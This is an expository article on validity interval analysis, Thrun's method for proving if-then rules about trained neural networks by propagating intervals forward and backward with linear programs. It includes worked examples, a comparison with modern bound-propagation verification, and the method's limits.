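# Validity interval analysis and its relation to bound propagation in neural network verification

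## What does it mean to prove a rule about a neural network?

Validity interval analysis is a procedure for checking if-then statements about a trained neural network. Sebastian Thrun presented it in the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, as a way to turn networks into rules people can read. A typical statement has the form "if the inputs lie within these ranges, the network outputs this class", and the procedure tries to prove it for all the inputs in those ranges at once. Computer scientists now pursue a very similar aim in neural network verification. Many of their tools use bound propagation, which computes limits on the values that each part of a network can take.

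### Networks, boxes and rules

A layered feedforward network consists of simple processing units in layers. Values enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer. Each unit after the input layer first forms its *net input*, a weighted sum of the values it receives plus a constant:

netᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ xₖ + θᵢ

Here xₖ is the *activation* (the output value) of unit k, wᵢₖ is the weight on the link from unit k to unit i, and θᵢ is the bias of unit i. The unit then passes its net input through a transfer function σ, and the result is its own activation:

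xᵢ = σ(netᵢ)

In the networks of the early 1990s, σ was usually the logistic function, or "sigmoid", σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Many newer networks use max(0, z) instead. Both functions are monotone, meaning that a larger net input never gives a smaller activation. So if a net input lies between a and b, the activation must lie between σ(a) and σ(b), with no need to check the points in between.

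Once training has fixed its weights and biases, a neural network is a function from input vectors to output vectors. Classification also requires a procedure for turning the output vector into a class. A network with a single output unit usually assigns an input to class C when the unit's activation exceeds a threshold t, such as 0.5. If there is one output unit per class, the most active unit determines the class.

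A *box* is a set of inputs defined by one interval per coordinate, such as all patients aged 30 to 40 with a cholesterol level between 180 and 200. A coordinate that does not matter gets its full range. A *rule*, written I → C, is the claim that the network assigns class C to every input in the region I. Below, I is nearly always a box.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A single unit has five inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. It outputs 1 exactly when its net input is above zero. The rule "if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₅ = 0, the output is 1" fixes three of the inputs. Those inputs and the bias contribute 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the two free inputs, x₃ and x₄, add between 0 and 4. The net input therefore stays between 1 and 5, and the rule holds. Without the condition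 on x₅, the range would be −3 to 5, and the rule would be false because the unit outputs 0 when x₁, x₂ and x₅ are 1 and x₃ is 0.

The argument bounds the worst case, so it doesn't require running the network on the four inputs that the rule covers. It would work equally well if x₃ and x₄ could take any value between 0 and 1. A proof for a single unit needs nothing more. Hidden layers make the problem hard because a free input then reaches the output by several routes, and may increase it along one and decrease it along another.

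### Rule extraction around 1990

Rule extraction is the attempt to describe what a trained network computes in rules that a person can follow. The people who first wanted such rules mostly wanted to understand their networks. They had little to examine except the weights, and a typical network already had hundreds or thousands of those. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and count 81 distinct methods in the 89 papers they reviewed.

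Craven divides the early methods into local and global ones. A local method writes rules for each hidden and output unit separately. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe the usual approach. They assume that every unit is either almost fully on, with an activation near 1, or almost fully off. Each link then contributes its whole weight or nothing, and the unit acts as a yes-or-no condition on the units that feed it. The algorithm looks for sets of links whose weights guarantee that the unit switches on, regardless of what the other links contribute. It tries single links first, then pairs, then larger sets, and writes a rule for each set it finds. It then chains the rules together, so that "the output is on if h₁ is on" and "h₁ is on if x₁ and x₂ are on" give "the output is on if x₁ and x₂ are on".

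The number of possible sets doubles with every additional link, so practical versions limit the search. Towell and Shavlik concede that the extracted rules can also accept cases that the network rejects and miss cases that it accepts. They attribute most of these errors to small weights, which appear in no rule but add up.

A global method's rules describe the outputs directly in terms of the inputs, without mentioning hidden units. Many global methods propose a candidate rule and then test it against the whole network. Craven classifies validity interval analysis as a global method. El Mekkaoui and colleagues instead call it "eclectic", their term for methods that look inside the network but still state rules from inputs to outputs.

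Thrun left the local approach because unit-by-unit translation works well only when each unit has few incoming links and activations are close to binary. Some researchers used special training procedures or architectures to produce such networks. Ordinary training often produces a *distributed representation* instead, in which a meaningful feature corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units and each hidden unit contributes to several features. Thrun writes that the individual units in such a network typically "do not represent clear, logical entities".

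A rule that treats hidden units as strictly on or off can be wrong when their activations are graded. Suppose an output unit is connected to three hidden units, each with a weight of 4, and has a bias of −5. If the hidden units are strictly on or off, the output's net input is positive exactly when at least two of them are on, and a local method would extract that rule. Now let all three have an activation of 0.45. Each counts as off, so the rule predicts that the net input is not positive, but it is actually 3 × 4 × 0.45 − 5 = 0.4.

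One option is to build networks that make rules easier to extract. Towell and Shavlik do not think that assuming units are either on or off is a serious limitation, since a slight change to the logistic function makes units behave more like switches. Their networks also start as hand-written rules, so the units have meanings from the outset. Thrun objects that requiring such networks would exclude most existing ones, whose builders had barely considered rule extraction, and would discourage the distributed representations that many people credit for a network's ability to generalise. Craven's objection seems more decisive. He argues that a network with a special architecture or training procedure will probably learn something different from a standard one. If the standard network is the one that performs well, rules extracted from the special network do not explain how it does so.

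### Why trying out inputs is not enough

Treating the network as a whole removes the need for tidy units, but we still need a way to test a candidate rule. The obvious way is to run the network on some inputs and check its outputs. *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model* (Saito and Nakano, 1988) introduced one of the earliest extraction methods, for yes-or-no inputs. As Craven describes it, the method tests each rule with just two runs. The first run sets the inputs that the rule requires to be true to 1 and all others to 0. The second run also sets the inputs that the rule requires to be false to 1. The method accepts the rule if the network outputs the class in the first run but not in the second.

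The second run checks that the negative conditions matter, but a false rule can still pass both runs. Suppose the network outputs the class only when x₁ is true and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all false. The method limits how many negative conditions a rule may have, and if the limit is two, it may consider the candidate "x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ false". The first run sets x₁ to 1 and the rest to 0, and the network outputs the class. The second sets x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 1, and the network does not output the class. The rule passes, but it is false because it also covers the input where only x₁ and x₄ are 1, and the network does not output the class for that input.

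Craven traces the error to the cap on negative conditions. The test also has a more basic weakness, because only its first run satisfies the rule's conditions. With n yes-or-no inputs and k conditions, the region that the rule describes contains 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of input values, and the test checks only one of them.

More runs would help but could not prove the rule, because a box of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and one bad point makes a rule false. If the network gives the wrong class on one ten-thousandth of the box, a thousand random samples will miss that part about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Sampling can refute a rule or help estimate how often it fails, but proving a rule over a continuous region requires an argument about all the points together, like the one for the five-input unit above. Gallant's 1993 test took a similar approach, sending intervals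 forward through the network instead of single values.

A rule test is *sound* if it never accepts a false rule. Saito and Nakano's test can accept false rules, so it is not sound. A test that accepts nothing is sound, so sound tests should also be judged by how many true rules they confirm. A test is *complete* if it settles every rule, true or false. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) similarly requires a complete algorithm to reach a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

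### Proof by excluding counterexamples

To prove I → C is to show that no input in I leads to any class other than C. For a network with one output unit and threshold t, Thrun takes the intervals that describe I and adds the opposite of the desired conclusion, that the output activation lies between 0 and t. If no run of the network can satisfy all these intervals together, there is no counterexample and the rule is proved. Thrun describes this more loosely, writing that the contradiction proves "I → not C" to be incorrect and that I → C therefore holds. But a single input in I with class C would be enough to make "I → not C" incorrect. The contradiction establishes the stronger claim that the rule needs, that no input in I falls outside C.

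The task is now to show that a set of conditions has no solution. When the conditions are linear, the standard tool is a *linear program*, the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Suppose that x and y each lie between 0 and 1 and that x + 2y is at most 2. The two intervals alone would allow x + y to reach 2, but the third condition lowers the maximum to 1.5, at x = 1 and y = 0.5. If x + y must also be at least 1.6, no pair of values meets all the conditions. The simplex algorithm, which Thrun used, finds the best value or establishes that the conditions have no solution. A whole network is nonlinear because of its transfer functions, so Thrun applied linear programs to one layer of weights at a time.

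Modern verification problems have the same form. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as showing that the output f(x) lies in a set Y whenever the input x lies in a set X. A rule I → C is the case where X is a box and Y contains the outputs that count as class C. The properties need not concern classes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) discusses a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. One required property is that if an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60, then the network's score for "do nothing" stays below 1,500. In this network, a low score marks the preferred action. The condition is a box with some coordinates unrestricted, and the conclusion is an inequality on one output.

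The negation that Thrun added by hand is now part of the file format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the common language for such problems, in which a basic query lists bounds on the inputs and then a condition on the outputs that describes the failure. To prove that the first output always exceeds the second, a user writes that the first is less than or equal to the second and asks whether any input within the bounds makes this true. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists having to negate the property manually as a shortcoming of the format. In the field's annual competition, a tool proves a property by showing that the query has no solution and refutes it by producing one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The scoring reflects how much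 the organisers care about soundness, since a correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

The mathematics behind a proved rule treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Roy and colleagues note that verifiers often ignore this difference, and Ladner and colleagues warn that an input extremely close to the boundary of a property can fall on either side of it depending on numerical details. Thrun's definitions also use real-valued activations, so a rule his method proves could in principle fail for such an input when the network runs on a computer.

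## How does validity interval analysis move intervals forward and backward?

Validity interval analysis assigns each unit i a *validity interval* [aᵢ, bᵢ], the range in which its activation may lie. A rule's conditions limit the input intervals, and its negated conclusion limits the output interval. The analysis then narrows the intervals one at a time, discarding activations that the other intervals make impossible. If a unit has no possible activation left, no input to the network produces activations within all the starting intervals.

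A run of the network gives every unit one activation, which produces a list of numbers (x₁, …, xₙ). Thrun calls the list *admissible* if each activation lies in its unit's interval, and calls a set of intervals *consistent* if at least one admissible list exists. The list has to come from an actual run because the weights restrict which activations can occur together. Suppose a hidden unit copies its input. If the input's interval is [0, 0.3] and the hidden unit's is [0.6, 1], the two are inconsistent even though neither is empty, because no number lies in both.

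Thrun described the method most fully in a 1993 University of Bonn technical report, *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*. That report is now hard to find, so the best sources are Thrun's 1995 paper, which gives the algorithm, and later descriptions by Craven and others, which cover some of the extensions.

### Starting intervals and the inverse transfer function

Each input unit starts with the interval that the rule gives it. If the rule fixes an input at 0.3, the interval is [0.3, 0.3]. A unit that the rule doesn't constrain gets the default interval [0, 1], which Thrun describes as "maximum ignorance" about it. In a network of logistic units, this default excludes no possible outputs because they always lie between 0 and 1. A unit that computes max(0, z) would need a default with no upper limit.

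Linear programs cannot handle the transfer function σ directly, so Thrun translates each interval for an activation into an interval for the net input behind it. The logistic function has the inverse

σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

so an activation between 0.2 and 0.8 corresponds to a net input between about −1.39 and 1.39. Below, [a′ᵢ, b′ᵢ] stands for the translated interval of unit i. An activation of 0 or 1 would require an infinite net input, which means that an interval such as [0, 0.5] becomes (−∞, 0] and the default [0, 1] becomes the whole number line. A unit with the default interval therefore puts no restriction on its net input.

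This translation loses no information. Because the logistic function always increases, an activation lies in [0.2, 0.8] exactly when the net input lies in the translated interval. Thrun notes that any monotone function will do. Some monotone functions have flat stretches, such as max(0, z), which is 0 for every negative z. The translation then has to keep every net input that could have produced an activation in the interval, so [0, 2] becomes (−∞, 2].

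### Narrowing the intervals around one layer of weights

Consider a single layer of weights that connects a layer of preceding units, P, to a layer of succeeding units, S. Once the intervals in S refer to net inputs, everything known about the two layers takes the form of linear inequalities:

aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ  for every unit k in P

a′ᵢ ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖ xₖ + θᵢ ≤ b′ᵢ  for every unit i in S

The weights and biases are fixed, so the only unknowns are the activations xₖ of the preceding units. The inequalities in the upper line describe a box. Each inequality in the lower line cuts a slice off that box, usually at a slant, because it constrains a weighted sum of several activations. In every admissible run, the preceding activations lie in the part that remains.

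The *forward phase* updates the succeeding units. For each unit i in S, the procedure solves two linear programs under all of these inequalities, one to find the smallest possible net input and one to find the largest. It then applies the transfer function to both results:

âᵢ = σ(min netᵢ)  and  b̂ᵢ = σ(max netᵢ)

The new lower bound is the larger of the old bound aᵢ and âᵢ, and the new upper bound is the smaller of the old bound bᵢ and b̂ᵢ.

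The *backward phase* uses the same inequalities to update the intervals of the preceding units, so bounds on a layer's outputs can tighten the bounds on its inputs. For each unit k in P, two linear programs find the smallest and largest values of xₖ, and the procedure again adopts a new bound only if it is tighter.

Take a single succeeding unit with two inputs and the net input 4x₁ − 2x₂. Let x₁ lie in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], and suppose the unit's own activation has to lie in [0.2, 0.8]. The translated condition is

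−1.39 ≤ 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 1.39

In the forward phase, the smallest possible net input is 0, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the lower bound on the unit's activation rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The largest net input the inequalities allow is 1.39, so the upper bound stays at 0.8.

In the backward phase, x₁ can be largest when x₂ is 1, because that subtracts the most. Then 4x₁ is at most 1.39 + 2, so x₁ is at most about 0.85. Similarly, x₂ can be smallest when x₁ is at its minimum of 0.5. Then 2 − 2x₂ ≤ 1.39, so x₂ is at least about 0.31. The other two bounds do not change, so the input intervals shrink from [0.5, 1] and [0, 1] to [0.5, 0.85] and [0.31, 1].

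The new box is smaller, but it still contains points that violate the condition. At x₁ = 0.85 and x₂ = 0.31, for instance, the net input is 2.78 and the activation is about 0.94, above the limit of 0.8. The linear programs took the slanted boundary into account, but the procedure records only an interval for each unit, and a box cannot represent a slanted boundary. This loss matters only when the procedure uses the intervals for another layer of weights without the slanted inequality, because within this layer the inequality remains among the constraints.

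### Repeating the process across layers

A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights. The hidden units are the succeeding units of the first layer and the preceding units of the second, so their intervals carry information between the two. In a backward phase, a condition on the output can narrow the hidden units' intervals. The procedure then uses these narrower intervals to restrict the inputs when it processes the first layer of weights. The forward phases carry information from the inputs toward the output.

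Thrun applies both phases to each layer of weights in turn, then repeats the process. To simplify the description, he assumes that the network is arranged in layers and that adjacent layers are fully connected. He writes that the method also works for partly connected networks, networks without layers and recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, although he does not examine recurrent networks in the paper.

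No step can discard an admissible run. In such a run, the preceding activations satisfy all the inequalities, so every net input lies between the minimum and maximum that the linear programs find. The new bounds therefore still contain the run's activations. Because the procedure adopts a bound only when it is tighter, each interval either shrinks or stays the same.

Thrun derives convergence from this. A lower bound that never falls and never exceeds some limit must approach a fixed value, and the same goes for an upper bound that never rises. This argument does not guarantee that the bounds reach their final values in finitely many rounds, but a program can stop once the changes become negligible. Stopping early is safe because the intervals contain every admissible run at every stage, though the program may miss a contradiction that further rounds would have uncovered.

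Each round requires solving many linear programs, so the number of rounds matters in practice. Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, proved that a network with a single layer of weights needs only one round. In the two-input example above, the forward and backward phases found the exact minimum and maximum of each quantity under the inequalities. Adding those values as new bounds removes no further points, so a second round would give the same answers. With several layers, narrowing the intervals in one layer can allow those in another to narrow further. For these networks, Maire proved an exponential average rate of convergence, which means roughly that the remaining distance to the final intervals shrinks by a constant factor per round on average.

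For a layer of weights connecting p preceding units to s succeeding ones, the two phases together solve 2p + 2s linear programs, each with p unknowns. The network in Thrun's robot arm experiment had four input, five hidden and four output units, so each of its two layers of weights required 18 programs, or 36 per round. Two neighbouring layers of a thousand units each would require 4,000 programs with a thousand unknowns each time the procedure processed the weights between them. Thrun lists speed as a limitation for this reason, though the method converged reasonably fast in all of the paper's experiments.

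### Testing a rule

To test a rule I → C in a network with one output unit and threshold t, the procedure sets the input intervals to I, the output interval to the negated conclusion [0, t], and all hidden intervals to [0, 1]. With a logistic output unit and t = 0.5, the negated conclusion becomes the linear condition that the output unit's net input is at most 0.

The procedure then repeats its two phases until it reaches a contradiction or the intervals converge. A contradiction occurs when a linear program has no solution or a new lower bound is above the corresponding upper bound. Either one proves the rule. If the intervals converge without a contradiction, the rule remains undecided, because the procedure may have failed to detect that they are inconsistent.

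Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* quotes Thrun's 1993 report on these two outcomes but interprets them differently. In Zilke's description, the algorithm takes an example, enlarges the interval of a randomly chosen input and runs validity interval analysis. It keeps the larger interval if the analysis converges and restores the old one if the analysis finds a contradiction. Convergence would then confirm a rule, whereas Thrun's 1995 test confirms a rule by finding a contradiction.

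Convergence cannot confirm a rule. Suppose a one-unit network has net input 4x − 2 and assigns x to class C when the net input is positive, and the rule being tested is the false one that every x in [0, 1] belongs to C. With the negated conclusion, 4x − 2 ≤ 0, the interval for x converges to [0, 0.5] without a contradiction. With the conclusion itself, 4x − 2 ≥ 0, it converges to [0.5, 1], also without a contradiction. An algorithm that treated either result as confirmation would accept the false rule.

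A run that settles can still prove part of a rule. Thrun points out that the procedure removes only parts of the original intervals that contain no admissible run. In the run with the negated conclusion, the procedure removed every x above 0.5. No such x can be a counterexample, so this proves the narrower rule "if x is above 0.5, the class is C", even though the test failed to prove the general rule.

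Zilke also classifies validity interval analysis as "pedagogical", a term for methods that treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs. That label does not fit the algorithm in Thrun's paper, which needs every weight and bias to set up its inequalities, although the rules it produces leave out the hidden units.

### A complete example: network A

The following network, called network A from here on, is small enough to calculate by hand but requires both directions. It has one input x in [0, 1], two hidden units and one output unit:

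h₁ = clip(x)

h₂ = clip(1 − x)

output net input = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.5

The function clip leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. It is monotone and keeps the arithmetic simpler than the logistic function would. The network assigns class C when the output's net input is positive.

The rule to prove is that every x in [0, 1] belongs to C. It is true because h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x for these inputs, so the hidden activations add up to 1 and the output's net input is always 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

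Sending intervals forward does not prove this. As x ranges over [0, 1], h₁ and h₂ each range over [0, 1]. The output's net input is −1.5 if both are 0 and 2.5 if both are 1, so the forward pass gives the interval [−1.5, 2.5]. The network never produces most of the values in that interval. For both hidden activations to be 0, x would have to be 0 and 1 at the same time, but the forward pass keeps a separate interval for each activation and loses the fact that both depend on x.

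Gallant's test, which only sends intervals forward, would therefore fail to confirm the rule for network A, though Thrun's method can confirm it. Craven writes that moving intervals backward as well gives tighter bounds, which allows Thrun's method to detect valid rules that Gallant's cannot.

Validity interval analysis adds the negated conclusion, that the output's net input is at most 0:

2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.5 ≤ 0,  or equivalently  h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.75

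Thrun's paper does not prescribe which layer of weights to visit first. Starting with the layer next to the output is convenient because the new condition is there. Since neither hidden activation can be negative, neither can exceed 0.75 without breaking the condition. The backward phase therefore lowers both upper bounds from 1 to 0.75.

The procedure now moves to the weights between the input and the hidden units. The new bound on h₁ means x ≤ 0.75. The new bound on h₂ means 1 − x ≤ 0.75, so x ≥ 0.25. The input must therefore lie in [0.25, 0.75].

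The forward phase for these weights also raises the lower bound of h₁ from 0 to 0.25, because h₂ is at most 0.75, which keeps x at 0.25 or more, and h₁ equals x. A linear program includes the inequalities of all the succeeding units at once, so a bound on one unit can tighten the interval of another that shares an input with it. By the same reasoning, h₂ also ends up in [0.25, 0.75].

In the second round, each hidden activation is at least 0.25 and their sum is still at most 0.75, so neither can be more than 0.5. This means x ≤ 0.5 and 1 − x ≤ 0.5, which leaves only x = 0.5. Both hidden activations must then be 0.5 as well.

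When the procedure returns to the output's weights, it finds a contradiction. The only remaining candidate has two activations of 0.5, which add up to 1, but the negated conclusion requires a sum of at most 0.75. Equivalently, the net input is 0.5, but it would have to be at most 0. No counterexample exists, so the rule is proved.

| Round | Weights | Condition used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden to output | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.75 | h₁ and h₂ in [0, 0.75] |
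| 1 | Input to hidden | x ≤ 0.75 and 1 − x ≤ 0.75 | x, h₁ and h₂ in [0.25, 0.75] |
| 2 | Hidden to output | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.75, both at least 0.25 | h₁ and h₂ in [0.25, 0.5] |
| 2 | Input to hidden | x ≤ 0.5 and 1 − x ≤ 0.5 | x = h₁ = h₂ = 0.5 |
| 3 | Hidden to output | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.75, both equal to 0.5 | Contradiction |

The procedure never derived that h₁ + h₂ = 1. It passed only separate intervals between the two layers of weights. The proof works because each round removes the inputs at both ends of the remaining interval, where one hidden activation would be too large to satisfy the negated conclusion. Removing them makes the condition stricter for the inputs that are left.

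The number of rounds depends on how clearly the rule holds. Suppose the negated conclusion requires h₁ + h₂ ≤ s for some number s slightly below 1. Each round then moves both ends of the input interval inward by 1 − s, and after n rounds x lies in

[n(1 − s), 1 − n(1 − s)]

until the contradiction appears. For network A, s is 0.75 and the ends move by 0.25 per round. If the output's bias were −1.98 instead of −1.5, the true net input would be 0.02 for every x and the rule would still hold. But s would be 0.99, the ends would move by only 0.01 per round, and it would take 50 rounds to reduce the input to x = 0.5. A program with a limit of 20 rounds would leave this true rule undecided.

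### Rules that are not boxes

The conditions so far have each concerned a single input or output, but linear programs can handle any linear inequality. Thrun writes that validity interval analysis can prove rules with arbitrary linear constraints. For example, a bank might want to test a rule for all applicants whose debts are no larger than their savings. Separate intervals for debts and savings can't describe that group exactly, but the inequality x₁ ≤ x₂ can, where x₁ is debts and x₂ is savings. The procedure only needs to add this inequality to those for the weights that leave the input layer. Both phases then apply it whenever they process those weights.

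A conclusion that consists of several inequalities needs one test for each, because a counterexample only has to violate one of them. Maire's rules, for example, have the form "if the input is in this box, the output is in that box". Suppose the conclusion is that an output activation lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A counterexample would have an output either below 0.4 or above 0.6. These two ranges do not form one interval, so each needs its own test. If both tests end in a contradiction, they prove the rule.

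In a network with one output unit per class, a rule claims that the unit for C has the largest activation. According to Craven, Thrun's method can extract rules of this kind because it accepts linear constraints on the outputs. The activations themselves are not linear functions of the hidden activations, but if all output units use the logistic function, the unit with the larger net input always has the larger activation. The condition for a counterexample in which unit r matches or beats unit c is therefore

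net_c − net_r ≤ 0

which is linear in the activations of the last hidden layer. With ten classes, nine such tests are enough to prove that unit c always wins.

It helps to compare the two outputs in one inequality instead of calculating an interval for each. Suppose h₁ lies in [0.6, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], and let the two net inputs be

net₁ = 3h₁ + h₂

net₂ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.5

When calculated separately, net₁ ranges from 1.8 to 3.5 and net₂ from 1.1 to 2.5. These intervals overlap, so we cannot tell from them which output is larger. The difference is net₁ − net₂ = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and its minimum is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the first output is always larger. The smallest value of net₁ requires h₂ = 0 and the largest value of net₂ requires h₂ = 0.5, so the two cannot occur in the same run, but the separate intervals do not account for this.

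Craven adds that Thrun also used linear constraints on the inputs to test *m-of-n rules*, which apply when at least m of n yes-or-no conditions are true. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik give the example "2 of {x₁, not x₂, x₃}", which means "x₁ and not x₂, or x₁ and x₃, or not x₂ and x₃". They note that m-of-n rules are often much shorter and easier to understand than the equivalent rules written with "and" and "or". Requiring any 5 of 10 conditions would take 252 combinations, compared with three in this example.

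If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the value of "not x₂" is 1 − x₂. The example then becomes a single inequality:

x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2,  or equivalently  x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Suppose a unit has the net input 4x₁ − 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 2 and outputs class C when this is positive. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, the minimum is −6. With the m-of-n inequality, the minimum is 4 − 2 = 2, which contradicts the negated conclusion, so one test proves the rule. Without the inequality, the proof would need a separate box for each of the three combinations.

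The linear program treats the inputs as continuous, though, so it also considers points such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 0.5, which satisfy the inequality but are not yes-or-no cases. A proof is still valid, because it covers all the yes-or-no cases as well as these points. But if the network gives the wrong class at one of these points, the test will find no contradiction, even if the rule holds for every yes-or-no case.

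## What can it prove or refute, and why does it miss true rules?

No step of the procedure discards an admissible run, so the intervals still contain every such run after any number of rounds. If an interval becomes empty or a linear program has no solution, the starting intervals contained no run. This proves the rule when the starting intervals include the negated conclusion, because any run inside them would be a counterexample.

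A contradiction also appears after finitely many rounds if it appears at all. The points that satisfy one layer's inequalities form a closed and bounded set, which never grows from one round to the next. A nested sequence of such sets has an empty intersection only if one of the sets is empty.

### The possible outcomes

For a network with one output unit and threshold t, the procedure can test I → C by assuming that the output lies in [0, t], and the opposite rule, I → not-C, by assuming that it lies in [t, 1]. Together, the two tests have four possible results.

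| Output assumed in [0, t] | Output assumed in [t, 1] | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No contradiction | I → C is true |
| No contradiction | Contradiction | I → C is false, and no input in I belongs to C |
| No contradiction | No contradiction | Undecided |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | I contains no input |

The last row matters only for rules with extra linear constraints. For example, no input satisfies x₁ ≥ 0.8, x₂ ≤ 0.3 and x₁ ≤ x₂ together, so I → C and I → not-C both hold trivially, and proving the second does not refute the first. An ordinary box always contains an input, so proving I → not-C for a box does refute I → C.

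Validity interval analysis is a weak way to refute rules because it can refute a rule only if the network puts every input in I outside C. Most false rules are wrong for only part of their region. For the earlier unit with net input 4x − 2, neither test finds a contradiction. Running the network once at x = 0.2, however, gives a net input of −1.2, which refutes the rule that every x in [0, 1] belongs to C.

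An undecided rule may have a counterexample, as it does for that unit, or it may be true and the procedure has missed it.

### Network B: a true rule that the procedure misses

Network B computes the same function as network A but has two copies of each hidden unit:

h₁ = h₃ = clip(x)

h₂ = h₄ = clip(1 − x)

output net input = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 1.5

Each copy has a weight of 1, while network A has one unit with a weight of 2. The two networks give the same output for every input, so the rule that every x in [0, 1] belongs to C is true for both. The output's net input is again always 0.5.

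The negated conclusion is now

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ ≤ 1.5

In the backward phase, the linear program for the upper bound of h₁ can set the other three activations to 0. Then h₁ can be as large as 1 without breaking the condition, so its interval stays at [0, 1]. The same goes for the other three units. In network A, a hidden activation of 1 contributed 2 to the sum and broke the condition, which is how the proof started. Here no hidden interval shrinks, so the input interval cannot shrink either. The procedure converges in the first round and leaves the rule undecided.

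In every actual run, the four hidden activations are (x, 1 − x, x, 1 − x), which add up to 2. These points form a line segment inside the four-dimensional box, and none of them satisfies the negated conclusion. But the box also contains points that do, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), which the network can't produce because h₁ and h₃ are always equal. If the linear programs for the output weights included the equations h₁ = h₃ and h₂ = h₄, the negated conclusion would become 2h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ 1.5, and the proof would succeed as it did for network A.

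The procedure can still prove narrower rules about network B. Suppose the rule covers only inputs between 0.2 and 0.6. Then h₁ and h₃ lie in [0.2, 0.6], and h₂ and h₄ lie in [0.4, 0.8]. The condition limits h₁ to at most 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.5 and h₂ to at most 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.7. So x must lie in [0.3, 0.5]. For those inputs, the four activations add up to at least 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6, which contradicts the condition.

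If the current input range has width w, a round moves both ends inward by 0.5 − w. Ranges narrower than 0.5 shrink until a contradiction appears, and wider ones do not move. Sending intervals forward only, as Gallant's test does, would prove the rule just for ranges narrower than 0.25. The backward phase doubles that limit, but the whole range is still too wide. Splitting it into narrower pieces would allow the rule to be proved.

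### Why relations between hidden units disappear

Thrun lists this problem among the method's limitations. The method applies linear programming to each layer of weights separately, which leads to "an overly careful refinement of intervals" and can keep it from detecting correct rules. Craven attributes the same weakness to an assumption that the hidden units in a layer act independently. The method may therefore fail to confirm *maximally general* rules, which become false if any condition is dropped or loosened. For network B, it would confirm only rules that are more specific than necessary.

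Craven's wording describes what one layer's analysis passes to the next, but the procedure does not treat hidden units as independent at every step. In network A, the procedure used the upper bound on h₂ to raise the lower bound on h₁ while handling the input weights. It loses such relations only when it moves to the output weights.

Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but activations that merely rise and fall together cause the same kind of loss. Craven thinks activations are unlikely to be independent in most networks. Independence seems least likely in the networks Thrun most wanted to analyse, because their distributed representations spread each feature over many hidden units.

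Thrun considered replacing linear programming with a nonlinear method that optimises over several layers at once. This could prove more general rules, but Thrun warned that efficient nonlinear methods might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately. In a linear program, every local minimum is also global. A nonlinear method may stop at a local minimum that is not global, and if it returns a smallest net input of 0.3 when the true minimum is −0.1, the procedure will discard real counterexamples. Later verifiers keep some of the relations between units and still compute guaranteed bounds.

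For x between 0 and 1, clip changes nothing, so Network B is linear and proving the rule would take only a single linear program over both layers of weights. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states more generally that checking a network reduces to linear programming if every unit outputs its net input. The procedure fails on this easy problem because it works layer by layer.

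### How hard it is to check a rule

Other rules are hard for any method. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how difficult it is to decide whether a given rule holds for a given network. Wurm writes that, as far as the author knows, nobody had attempted to verify extracted rules before, which overlooks Thrun's test from three decades earlier. The paper covers four types of rule:

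| Type | What it can express | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Intervals for single inputs and outputs, combined with "and", "or" and "not" | If x₁ > 3 or x₂ < 1, the output is at least 1 |
| Oblique | The same combinations, but of any linear inequalities | If x₁ ≤ x₂, the output is at least 1 |
| M-of-n | At least, exactly or at most m of n such conditions hold | If two of three conditions hold, the output is at least 1 |
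| Monotonicity | A comparison between two inputs to the network | Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ never lowers the output |

A rule I → C is a simple propositional rule when I is a box. Wurm uses monotonicity rules to make precise "fuzzy" rules such as "if income is high and debt is low, the score is high". Monotonicity rules compare two runs of the network, but Wurm reduces them to oblique rules by treating two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network.

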